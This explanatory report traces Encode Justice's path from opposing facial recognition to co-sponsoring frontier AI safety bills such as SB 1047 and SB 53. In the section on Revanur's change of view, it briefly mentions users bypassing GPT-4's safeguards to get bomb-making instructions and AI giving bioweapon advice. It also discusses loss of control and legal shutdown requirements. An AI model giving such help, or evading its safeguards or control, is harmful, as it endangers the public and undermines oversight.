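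Dara Casey, a youth leader with Encode Justice, argued that facial recognition would have "chilling effects" in a place meant for learning. Kade Crockford of the ACLU branch warned that the police or immigration authorities might obtain a student's photograph just because the student went to class.

The programme, which the branch published in *Face Surveillance*, makes it possible to see who did what:

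- **Monday:** the ACLU ran a text and phone bank.
- **Tuesday:** participants watched and shared a recording of an August webinar that the three groups had hosted together.
- **Wednesday:** the Student Immigrant Movement ran a text bank.
- **Thursday:** participants posted short videos, for which the ACLU offered a campaign T-shirt.
- **Friday:** Encode Justice ran an email bank aimed at elected officials.

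The week was part of "Press Pause on Face Surveillance", a campaign the ACLU started in 2019, before Encode Justice existed. As part of ACLU-led campaigns, seven Massachusetts cities and towns, including Boston, had already stopped their police from using the technology.

The students asked for a ban on facial recognition in schools, but the bill they supported was a compromise between repair and a total ban. It would have prohibited government agencies from tracking or monitoring people by their faces in schools, libraries, parks and municipal buildings. Police could still have run a facial recognition search with a warrant, or without one in an emergency, and defendants identified this way would have gained new rights in court. The bill did not become law in that session. Encode Justice held another schools action in September 2024.

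In Washington, the group went further and called for a federal ban. Its leaders met staff from several senators' offices there in the summer of 2021, and by December it had a project, Stand Up to Surveillance, that combined this demand with teaching people how common surveillance is. More than 30 organisations had already announced a campaign for a ban on law enforcement use of face recognition in September 2019. Congress did not pass a ban. A moratorium bill had still only been introduced in 2023, when the digital-rights group's appeal *Tell Congress to Ban Federal Use of Face Recognition* asked supporters to write to their representatives.

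Encode Justice contributed mostly by bringing young people into campaigns that older organisations had started. Crockford praised the students for tracking bills at every level of government and called their work "very sophisticated". The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, began working with Encode Justice on a way for people to report harm from AI systems, but the two groups had not launched it by September 2021.

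### Workshops for high school students

The group relied less on larger organisations for its teaching. Its education director, Vidya Bharadwaj, emailed high school teachers, offering to present to their classes over Zoom. Members wrote lesson plans on AI in policing, health care, hiring and climate change. In one computer science class in Mississippi, Bharadwaj explained algorithmic bias by describing a house-price model that undervalues Black people's homes.

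Revanur thought that discussions of AI ethics shut out the people most affected by algorithms, because experts treated a doctorate as a requirement for taking part. Raksha Govind, who ran the Georgia chapter, told Mic that new members often said they didn't know much about computer science. The workshops therefore required little technical knowledge and used stories of people harmed by algorithms.

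In June 2021 Bharadwaj estimated that the presentations had reached more than 3,000 students in the previous four months. That September Revanur also told Metz the total was over 3,000, which suggests that either little teaching happened over the summer or the group was repeating a round number. By April 2023, according to InfluenceWatch, the group's website gave a total of more than 15,000. This is plausible, since it would mean about 630 new students a month after September 2021, compared with 750 a month in early 2021. All these figures came from the group itself, and they measure attendance, not what students learned or did afterwards.

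### The push for an AI Bill of Rights

In October 2021 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, announced that it would draw up a "bill of rights" for AI. Its leaders suggested that Americans should have a right to know when AI influences a decision about their civil rights, and to recourse if an algorithm harms them. They also proposed freedom from AI that nobody has carefully audited and from "pervasive or discriminatory surveillance". They suggested that the government could enforce these rights by refusing to buy products that violated them, requiring federal contractors to respect them, or adopting new laws.

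In Drollette's *Bulletin* interview, *Interview with Sneha Revanur, “the Greta Thunberg of AI”* (2024), Revanur recalled that Encode Justice first had contact with OSTP in early 2022. In May, it was one of 15 organisations listed as endorsing a statement by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a policy group that wanted the AI Bill of Rights to contain concrete principles and "avoid qualifiers". CAIDP's *Support the OSTP AI Bill of Rights* (2022) reproduces that statement and a later letter.

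OSTP had promised a final version for May, but by July none had appeared. Revanur and CAIDP's president, Marc Rotenberg, then published an opinion piece in The Hill, *Time to act now on AI Bill of Rights*, timed for the Senate hearing of Arati Prabhakar, the nominee to lead OSTP. They asked senators to get her commitment, before confirming her, to release the document. They hoped the document would lead to laws "with real teeth", such as the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill on bias in automated decisions, or to a federal agency devoted to AI.

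The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights came out in early October 2022, while CAIDP was still gathering signatures for another letter, which Revanur had signed, so that letter came too late to influence it. The summer's campaign may have helped, but OSTP had already been working on the document for months, and Revanur herself linked the delay to changes in the agency's leadership.

Revanur said that her part was "advising OSTP on crafting those principles" so that they reflected young people's priorities. OSTP's records confirm contact with Encode Justice but don't show what resulted. *Listening to the American People* lists the group among 56 participants in OSTP's meetings with companies and civil society, alongside Google, Meta, the ACLU and the US Chamber of Commerce. Some of those meetings concerned the Blueprint directly and others only provided useful background, but the list doesn't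 distinguish between them. OSTP's published list of respondents to its formal request for information on biometric technologies, which include facial recognition, names Fight for the Future and the ACLU of Massachusetts but not Encode Justice.

In the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), OSTP set out five principles:

- **Safe and effective systems:** developers should test a system before use and monitor it afterwards.
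- **Protection from algorithmic discrimination:** they should check for unequal effects on different groups and reduce them.
- **Data privacy:** people should have a say over how others use data about them.
- **Notice and explanation:** people should know when an automated system affects them, and why it produced its result.
- **Human alternatives:** people should be able to opt out "where appropriate" and reach a person who can fix mistakes.

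The principles covered any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, whether or not it used sophisticated AI. That scope suited Encode Justice's original cause, because even a simple points system for pretrial release would have qualified. Under the principles, a defendant could have expected an explanation of the score, tests for racial disparities and human consideration of the result.

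Two passages in the Blueprint, one calling for stronger protection of young people's data and the other opposing continuous surveillance in education, closely match the students' concerns. But speakers at OSTP's public panels had also raised facial recognition and exam monitoring in schools, so the wording can't be traced to Encode Justice. The Blueprint did not include the ban on facial recognition that the group wanted, and the earlier promise of freedom from "pervasive or discriminatory" surveillance had become freedom from "unchecked" surveillance. It also included the qualifiers that CAIDP had asked OSTP to avoid, including "where appropriate" and "whenever possible".

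The Blueprint was a white paper, not a law, a regulation or an order to federal agencies. OSTP wrote in its legal disclaimer that the document is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". Nobody could sue for a breach of its principles, and they placed no limit on lawful activity by the police or intelligence agencies. A police department that lawfully used facial recognition before October 2022 could therefore continue to do so. Revanur accepted this, telling Drollette that the principles were "a great starting point" but "not enforceable".

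In January 2025, on the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's main executive order on AI. His administration also took the Blueprint off the White House website, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* (2025), which credited the Blueprint with a "profound influence" on state and local rules. The Conference Board, a business research group, judged in *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* that such documents were "likely no longer operative". The text survives on an archived site with a banner describing the material as "frozen in time". By 2026 the White House was promoting a framework that would have Congress override state protections on AI. Like the Blueprint, that framework has no legal force of its own, as EPIC pointed out.

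## When and why did it take up catastrophic risk?

In 2022, while lobbying for the Blueprint, Encode Justice campaigned on bias, surveillance and people's rights against automated decisions. The earliest dated sign of a change is a letter on AI that the group and nine other youth organisations sent to Congress and the White House around the beginning of May 2023. "We're pivoting," Revanur told Politico. Over the next year the group went from acknowledging longer-term dangers to calling for a global authority to contain them, though most of its proposals still concerned other things.

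### From the youth letter to "an A.I. Chernobyl"

The Youth Open Letter on AI Risks, which Revanur helped to draft, called for more young people on AI oversight and advisory boards, according to TIME's September 2023 profile of her. The Hindu listed other demands, including structures for auditing AI products, corporate accountability and an independent regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. These demands could serve both algorithmic justice and the prevention of catastrophic risks. Such a regulator might reject a hiring program that discriminates or a chatbot that helps users make nerve agents.

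TIME placed the letter in the summer, but it was out by about 1 May, the date InfluenceWatch gives for the Politico profile.

It is less clear what the group was pivoting towards. The scepticism Revanur admitted to Politico was about generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound, whose risks include fraud and fake news as well as catastrophe. On 10 May her college newspaper, The Williams Record, reported on the letter in *Sneha Revanur ’26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice in AI regulation*. Revanur spoke there of a "growing tension" between present-day and longer-term risks, a tension the drafters had acknowledged in the letter. But she named only social media and the loss of jobs as subjects the group had added to bias, privacy and surveillance. So in May 2023 Encode Justice was aware of the argument about catastrophe but had not yet taken it up as a cause.

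Her best-known engagement that year was also about present harms. On 12 July 2023, Revanur and nine other civil society leaders met Vice President Kamala Harris. One was the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whose remarks appear in *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI, Civil Rights, & Consumer Protection* (Givens, 2023). The others ran organisations such as AARP, which represents older Americans, and the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation. According to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting with Consumer Protection, Labor, and Civil Rights Leaders on AI* (2023), they told Harris about scams aimed at older people, a biased algorithm that kept women from getting job interviews, and warehouse workers who skipped breaks because automated trackers monitored them. Officials spoke of "current and potential risks", but the readout does not mention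 weapons or loss of control.

Encode Justice later called the meeting "a watershed moment for youth engagement in AI policy", and such access was unusual for an 18-year-old. But she was invited as one of a group of civil rights, labour and consumer leaders, so the invitation is evidence of her standing in algorithmic justice, not of a new agenda.

The group explicitly took up catastrophic risk that October, when it published a joint statement on "both present harms and emerging threats" with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. In the *Bulletin* interview of January 2024, Revanur told Drollette that people could lose control of AI, but also discussed existing harms. The magazine's abstract still described the group's work in terms of its earlier concerns: biased algorithms in the justice system, facial recognition, surveillance, privacy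 and the erosion of democracy.

She was blunter a month later in *Meet the college student trying to protect you from an "A.I. Chernobyl"*, an interview with the newsletter The Ink (2024). She didn't want politicians to wait for such a disaster before taking AI seriously. She began with familiar concerns, saying that AI amplifies "the worst of human nature" and that dishonest politicians use it to spread lies. Then she turned to "new threats that were not within the realm of human capabilities before". She cited reports that AI could give instructions for making biological weapons, that users could bypass the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 to get bomb-making instructions, and that a drug-discovery system could propose chemical weapons.

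"Not within the realm of human capabilities" is too strong, since people made bombs and chemical weapons long before AI. AI might change how much skill and time it takes to make them. Revanur partly conceded this, adding that AI might be amplifying human problems here too. Still, her view had clearly changed since 2021, when she had expected existing harms to spread and had not foreseen "radically new" ones.

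### AI 2030

On 16 May 2024, days before governments met in Seoul for a summit on AI safety, Encode Justice published its first full programme, *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024). *AI 2030* made five calls to world leaders and broke them down into 22 goals for governments and companies. Revanur, who was 19, wrote it with Sunny Gandhi, Luke Drago, Adam Billen and Lysander Mawby, who were all 22.

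| Call | Number of goals | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Build trust and human connection | 9 | Labels on AI-generated content and political advertising, limits on deepfakes, a way to opt out of chatbots and content targeting |
| Protect our fundamental rights and freedoms | 4 | Public impact assessments, independent audits for discrimination, redress in court or through a public agency |
| Secure our economic future | 3 | Research into AI that assists workers, a global retraining fund, possibly a universal basic income |
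| Ban fully automated weapons of destruction | 2 | A treaty against offensive weapons that lack meaningful human control, AI for peacekeeping |
| Cooperate for a safer today and tomorrow | 4 | A global AI authority, a global safety institute, national rules for advanced models, a fairer spread of AI's benefits |

Only three of the 22 goals are mainly about catastrophic risk from advanced models: the global authority, the safety institute and the national rules. With the weapons treaty there are four, the same number as for discrimination and rights. Nine goals concern information, personal data and people's relationships with machines, three concern work, and the last two concern peacekeeping and the distribution of AI's benefits and environmental harms. Even the three catastrophic-risk goals have other purposes. The institute's scientists, for instance, would try to make AI models "more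 equitable" as well as more controllable.

The group had moved further than a count of its goals would show, because the goals differed so much in size. A company could label its AI-generated images within months. The global authority would set safety standards, limit the spread of the most dangerous capabilities, monitor the movement of large-scale computing hardware worldwide and have the power to enforce its rules on every participating country. The national rules were closer to ordinary legislation. They would have governments track the training of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which companies build many products), require evaluations of the most advanced ones and make negligent developers liable. Encode Justice was pursuing similar aims in California that year as a co-sponsor of SB 1047.

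The authors also kept much of the older argument. They cited wrongful arrests of Black people after faulty facial recognition matches, and repeated the students' point that even an unbiased system could do harm if the police used it to over-police the same neighbourhoods. But the 22 goals do not include the ban on government use of facial recognition that the group had demanded in 2021. Instead, the authors asked for audits and for operators to modify or suspend harmful systems.

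Prominent people on both sides of the AI debate signed the platform. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading computer scientists who warn of catastrophe, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, and Maya Wiley, a civil rights leader who had been at the Harris meeting, also signed. Other signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. In TIME that June, Revanur wrote that the university clubs and youth groups behind the platform represented more than 15,000 young people.

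The platform had 22 goals, so a signature alone doesn't show which ones a person cared about. South China Morning Post's *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030* (2024) quoted two signatories on their reasons. Audrey Tang, who had been Taiwan's digital minister until that week, praised the platform's attention to "inclusivity and safety". Neil Zhu Xiaohu, founder of a Chinese centre for the safety of human-level AI, hoped for "a safety-first approach in the next few years".

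Revanur and Drago also stressed different things in different outlets. In the *Washington Post* report that Encode reprinted, Revanur talked about disinformation in the year she would first vote, and about teenage girls targeted by deepfakes. Drago told the South China Morning Post that catastrophic risk was a promising subject for cooperation between the United States and China because both had been open to discussing it. In her TIME article of 5 June, Revanur accused AI companies of gambling with her generation's safety in a race to "superhuman intelligence", and raised the possibility of a terrorist getting advice from AI on a bioweapon.

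Two days later, Quach (2024) interviewed Revanur for Semafor in *What Gen Z wants from AI policymakers* and asked for young people's top concerns about AI. Revanur named chatbots that replace friends, family and therapists. The question was about young people in general, so her answer doesn't show how she ranked the dangers herself. Together with the count of goals, though, it suggests that in mid-2024 catastrophic risk was one of several serious concerns for the group and not yet its organising purpose.

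### What Revanur changed her mind about

In 2026, Revanur told 80,000 Hours that she had originally feared society would give AI "more and more authority", starting with areas like criminal justice, and "gradually hand over the keys". She still has that fear. In the same interview, she worried about what a president with superintelligence might do and asked whom people would trust "to hold the keys".

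In 2020 she was what she now calls "a capabilities sceptic", and thought people would put too much trust in weak AI systems. By 2026 she thought people were underestimating how capable AI had become.

The reversal affects which safeguards make sense. If a court relies on a risk score that is wrong a third of the time, roughly the error rate of COMPAS, independent testing will expose the errors and the court can stop relying on it. But if the software is almost always right, testing will give officials a good reason to rely on it more, and over the years they may pass it so many decisions that nobody keeps the knowledge or the power to overrule it. Accuracy tests don't prevent this, so campaigners have to ask for other safeguards, such as tests for dangerous abilities and a guaranteed way for humans to intervene.

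Some of Revanur's older arguments, however, were about technology that works well. In 2021 she said that facial recognition algorithms are also "dangerous when they're accurate." Accurate facial recognition is dangerous because a government or police force might use it against people, while a highly capable AI system might also be dangerous because nobody can control it.

Her account of a constant concern about a gradual transfer of power to machines may also be partly hindsight. She didn't describe the problem in those terms in 2021. Her statements then were mostly about racial bias, and her group's slogan, "tools of oppression", implies that the institutions using algorithms are to blame. But the idea fits Proposition 25 well, since a high score alone would have kept someone in jail until arraignment.

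### A chatbot story and a year of ChatGPT

Revanur has named two triggers for her change of mind. One is a February 2023 newspaper report on a chatbot. The other, which she gave to 80,000 Hours, is her daily use of language models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during her first year at college. Both fit a change by May 2023, and both may be true. But daily use is the better explanation, because Revanur said she had misjudged the models' capability, and months of use would have shown her more of the tasks they can do than a report of how one chatbot behaved on one occasion.

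Evidence from closer to the time also supports it. In September 2023 she told TIME that her friends had begun using ChatGPT for everything from emails to professors to break-up messages. She was arguing that a generation that uses the technology so heavily should have a say in regulating it, but her remarks also show that ChatGPT was part of her everyday life in the months when the group changed direction.

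Revanur came to take catastrophic risk seriously because she had been wrong about language models. She had dismissed the idea that they would become so capable, and when they did, she stopped trusting the habits of thought behind that dismissal. To avoid being "blindsided again", she said, she had to accept a degree of extrapolation that at first felt uncomfortable.

This is a good reason to take a wider range of futures seriously, and progress since 2023 has supported her later view of what AI can do. But someone who underestimated chatbots still needs separate evidence before believing in a particular catastrophe, such as evidence that AI can help an amateur make a weapon or that people could lose control of it. The reports she cited to The Ink provided such evidence, but only about weapons.

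She was firm that no specific argument had persuaded her. Friends who knew about her advocacy had tried to reason with her about more powerful AI, but at first this did little to break down what she called her "cognitive walls". Later in the interview she gave reflection more credit, saying she had changed her mind only by stepping back and asking whether she was "fundamentally wrong about things in the world". The two remarks are compatible if using the models made her willing to ask that question.

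### Why 2023?

Personal experience of a working system explains the timing of the group's shift better than information alone. If new evidence prompted the shift, it should have come soon after ChatGPT's release, whether or not politicians were listening, and it came within about five months. But the evidence was newer to Revanur than to the world. OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, weeks before she founded the group, and researchers had published the drug-discovery result in March 2022, when she was working on the AI Bill of Rights. She admits that anyone following the trends in deep learning, the technique behind these models, could have seen more powerful AI coming.

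A political opening is another possible cause. In that case, the group should have moved after officials showed interest, and towards the subjects that interested them. The order of events in 2023 is awkward for this theory:

- **Around March:** Elon Musk and other technology figures sign a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing next-generation AI.
- **About 1 May:** the ten youth organisations' letter is out, and Politico publishes its profile of Revanur.
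- **4 May:** Harris and senior officials meet the heads of four AI companies.
- **30 May:** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other industry leaders sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- **12 July:** Harris meets Revanur and the other civil society leaders.

The meeting with the companies, described in *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs on Advancing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (White House, 2023), and the extinction statement both came too late to have prompted the youth letter. The pause letter came earlier. Its signatories warned of "potentially catastrophic effects on society", as Meyer (2023) recalled in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, and the students could have seen that warning before they wrote. But the pause letter came from technology figures rather than officials, so it is weak evidence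 of a political opening. The students may also have sensed that officials were becoming interested before any meeting took place.

Even so, it is hard to see the change as a bid for invitations. Revanur's invitation that July was to talk about discrimination, workers and consumers, so Encode could have kept its old agenda if it only wanted access to Harris. Political opportunity explains the date of AI 2030 much better. Revanur told the *Washington Post* that with the Seoul summit approaching, "we want young people and their concerns to be on the agenda".

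The influence of the AI safety community, the researchers and campaigners who work on catastrophic risk, is harder to date. If they had converted the group, contact should have come before the change. Some may have, since friends were making the case to Revanur before she accepted it, but by her account they did not persuade her. The partnership with the Future of Life Institute came about six months after "we're pivoting". By May 2024 the ties were clear. A forum post about the platform, *AI 2030*, on a site that mirrors LessWrong, where many people discuss AI risk, reported more than 300 signatories about a day after the launch. They included Max Tegmark, the institute's president. The writer also said there had been "little youth activist work on AI", which suggests that Encode Justice's first four years had made little impression on at least one person in those circles.

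This order of events suggests that the community strengthened a change that had already begun. But people don't always know what has influenced them. ChatGPT led many students to worry about cheating, jobs or fake news. Revanur saw it as an early sign of machines beyond human control, and her friends' arguments may have given her that interpretation even though they hadn't convinced her at the time. Her denial still deserves some weight, because she made it to 80,000 Hours, whose audience prizes careful argument and would have been pleased to hear that an argument had won her over.

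Pressure from members is the explanation with the least evidence. If it were right, chapters would probably have demanded the change before the leaders made it, but the public statements of 2023 and 2024 contain no sign of a member vote or revolt. The network was growing quickly, from about 250 volunteers in September 2021 to 600 in May 2023 and 1,000 a year later. New recruits who were used to ChatGPT may well have brought new worries, but just as possibly the new agenda attracted them. The home page's examples of chapter work include students opposing school surveillance in New Jersey and "techno-authoritarianism" in Egypt. If members shaped AI 2030, they are more likely to be responsible for its nine goals on trust and human connection than for the global authority.

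Funding could also have pushed the group towards catastrophic risk, although the donors The Hindu named in 2023 included the Omidyar Network and the We Are Family Foundation, which had backed it when it was campaigning for algorithmic justice.

First-hand experience of new evidence is the explanation that best fits the dates, and the pause letter and the safety community may have helped direct the change. Revanur's interview explains how one founder changed her mind, but AI 2030 had four other authors, who may have reached the same position in other ways. The group's internal messages from November 2022 to May 2023 could show whether her colleagues changed their minds before or after she did.

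## Which frontier AI laws has it worked on, and what difference did it make?

When Encode Justice published AI 2030 in May 2024, it was already trying to get part of that programme into law. It was one of three co-sponsors of SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco that would have made developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The group then co-sponsored SB 53, a milder successor that Newsom signed, and campaigned for similar laws in New York and Illinois. It has also fought federal attempts to override such laws.

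### What a co-sponsor does

In California, a bill's author is the legislator whose name is on it, and its sponsor is usually an outside group that gave that legislator the idea or wording (Micheli, 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*).

A sponsor does much of the work of getting a bill passed. *Sponsoring a Bill in the California Legislature* (LeBov and Micheli, 2023) warned lobbyists that they would become "an adjunct of the legislator and their staff". Before the bill exists, the sponsor researches the problem, drafts the language, writes a fact sheet and sounds out committee staff, the Department of Finance and the governor's office. Later it recruits allies, negotiates with opponents and finds witnesses. The public hearing matters less than this work, because a witness gets about two minutes and most committee members have already made up their minds.

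A sponsor has no vote, however, and Revanur told 80,000 Hours that many of the decisions on both Californian bills were ultimately Wiener's.

LeBov and Micheli described a dilemma that Encode would soon face. A sponsor who expects to compromise may want to start with an ambitious bill, but such a bill can attract so much hostility that later concessions don't save it.

### SB 1047: thresholds, duties and liability

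The other co-sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group. That group was mainly interested in CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers who can't afford the hardware that AI companies use.

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as preserved in AGORA, covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered new versions of such a model if the further training cost over $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included damage on that scale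 from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Before training a model, a developer would have had to put protections against theft in place, publish a safety protocol with only limited redactions, and be able to shut the model down completely. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have used or released the model. It would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, get an outside audit every year.

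Companies that rent out computing power would also have had to find out who was buying enough of it to train a covered model, and why. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations, including updates to the 10²⁶ threshold.

Revanur later said that even the word "liability" had been politically toxic. But SB 1047 did not impose strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. The attorney general would have had to prove a violation, such as a failure to take reasonable care, and a court could have compared the developer's precautions with those of its competitors. If the violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just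 above the cost threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also have awarded damages and ordered a company to stop.

### Supporters, opponents and the veto

The blog Astral Codex Ten has the fullest account of the campaign. Its author supported the bill and relied on anonymous sources who also supported it. Elon Musk's company xAI backed the bill, as did Anthropic after the legislature adopted some of its suggestions. OpenAI, Meta and Google, three of the biggest AI companies, opposed it, which makes it hard to believe some opponents' claim that the bill was a scheme by big AI companies to burden smaller rivals.

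The objection about open-source AI, in which developers let anyone download a model, was more serious. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would effectively destroy open-source AI. In the text that AGORA preserved, the shutdown requirement applied only to copies under the developer's control, so copies on other people's computers were exempt. Her worry applied more strongly to the requirement that developers take reasonable care over what other people might turn their models into, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

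Encode Justice worked on the coalition supporting the bill. Revanur said it brought in labour unions and Hollywood actors and coordinated letters of support. Dean Ball, a policy writer who criticised the bill, confirmed part of this when he complained that the group had recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. He wrote that some of them dismissed the possibility of catastrophe and simply disliked AI. That is a fair reason not to read too much into their support, but his complaint is good evidence that Encode Justice did the recruiting, since he had no reason to flatter the group.

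The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry to stop it. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only law might be justified. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or working in a high-risk setting, so it would apply strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions.

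Astral Codex Ten dismissed the first objection as a pretext and doubted that anyone believed it. But some groups did argue it. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote that small companies can build dangerous models too, and said they had taken the same position on SB 1047. Still, it is an odd reason for a veto, because the veto left both small and large models without these rules. The second objection works well for ordinary products. If a law firm adapts a model for legal work, the state can regulate the law firm, but it cannot regulate a terrorist who adapts a model to design a weapon, which was the sort of case the bill was meant to address.

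After Governor Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action called the veto "a setback for responsible AI development around the world" and promised to keep working on legislation (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

### SB 53: what went and what stayed

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to report on frontier models. Li, a prominent critic of SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their report, published in June 2025, covered transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation, and it helped set the terms for SB 1047's successor.

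Wiener wrote much of this into SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored it, this time with the Secure AI Project. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the official analysis of a late version, the bill took "a very light-touch approach". (The analysis also shows why lists of supporters need care: Encode appears on this one three times, under three names.)

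The main difference from SB 1047 is that this law lets companies decide how safe to be. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and must follow it. The law does not forbid releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

SB 1047 would have required developers to maintain a shutdown capability. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed only that they disclose whether they had one, and the September analysis does not list even that among the bill's requirements. An earlier version would also have required outside audits from 2030, but that requirement was removed. Revanur called the audits "very central" to the original bill and said her side had to negotiate them away.

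Legislators made other concessions to opponents. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For any company large enough to face the main duties, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

The remaining requirements mostly concern disclosure. Along with the framework, a large developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Employees who work on these risks can report dangers to the attorney general, and the company must also give them an anonymous internal channel.

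Encode is proudest of SB 53's rules on internal use. Companies run their newest models in-house before releasing them, and never release some of them, so reports due only at release would miss those models. The law requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. Revanur said industry wanted to remove this requirement and that it survived mainly because Encode and its allies "negotiated really hard".

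The record supports the first half of that claim. The Chamber of Commerce and the two trade groups called quarterly reports unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of them. The record also shows that the provision was a compromise. SB 1047 would have made developers assess a model before using it internally, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies disclose their internal assessments to the public. Under the final rule, companies give a summary only to the state, in confidence.

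### New York and Illinois

Organisations rarely get such a formal role outside California. Encode was an outside supporter of the Illinois law and of New York's RAISE Act, which the assembly member Alex Bores and the state senator Andrew Gounardes carried. It says it "helped pass" both laws.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act is much weaker than earlier ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it protected whistleblowers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, and the state then overhauled it. The law that takes effect in 2027 has penalties of $1 million and $3 million and no protection for whistleblowers, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. *Show Your Work* (2026), from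 the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says an audit requirement was also dropped after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York still requires one audit when a developer first becomes large enough, but Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers found no such duty.

Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which passed the state House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor will check whether the company follows its own framework, but not whether the framework is good. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything it had promised and still release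 something risky.

The table compares the four measures, using the versions of the three laws that are now on the books.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | Signed September 2025 | Signed December 2025, then amended | Signed July 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
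| Who has the main duties | Any developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
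| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Encode's role | Co-sponsor | Co-sponsor | Outside supporter | Outside supporter |
| Position in late 2026 | Never became law | In force | Starts January 2027 | Starts January 2027, main duties 2028 |

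California's law has been in force since January 2026, and by November New York had opened registration for the developers its law will cover, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

### Industry's case against state rules

Companies' most common objection to state AI laws is that fifty states could write fifty different ones. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, described an "emerging patchwork", and even Anthropic, in its letter supporting SB 53, said it would prefer a federal law. So far, though, California, New York and Illinois use the same computing threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, and Davis Wright Tremaine judged that together their laws amount to a national standard in practice. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reported that Illinois legislators were pursuing a "de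 facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists, and an OpenAI representative told an Illinois Senate committee that aligned state laws could help create one.

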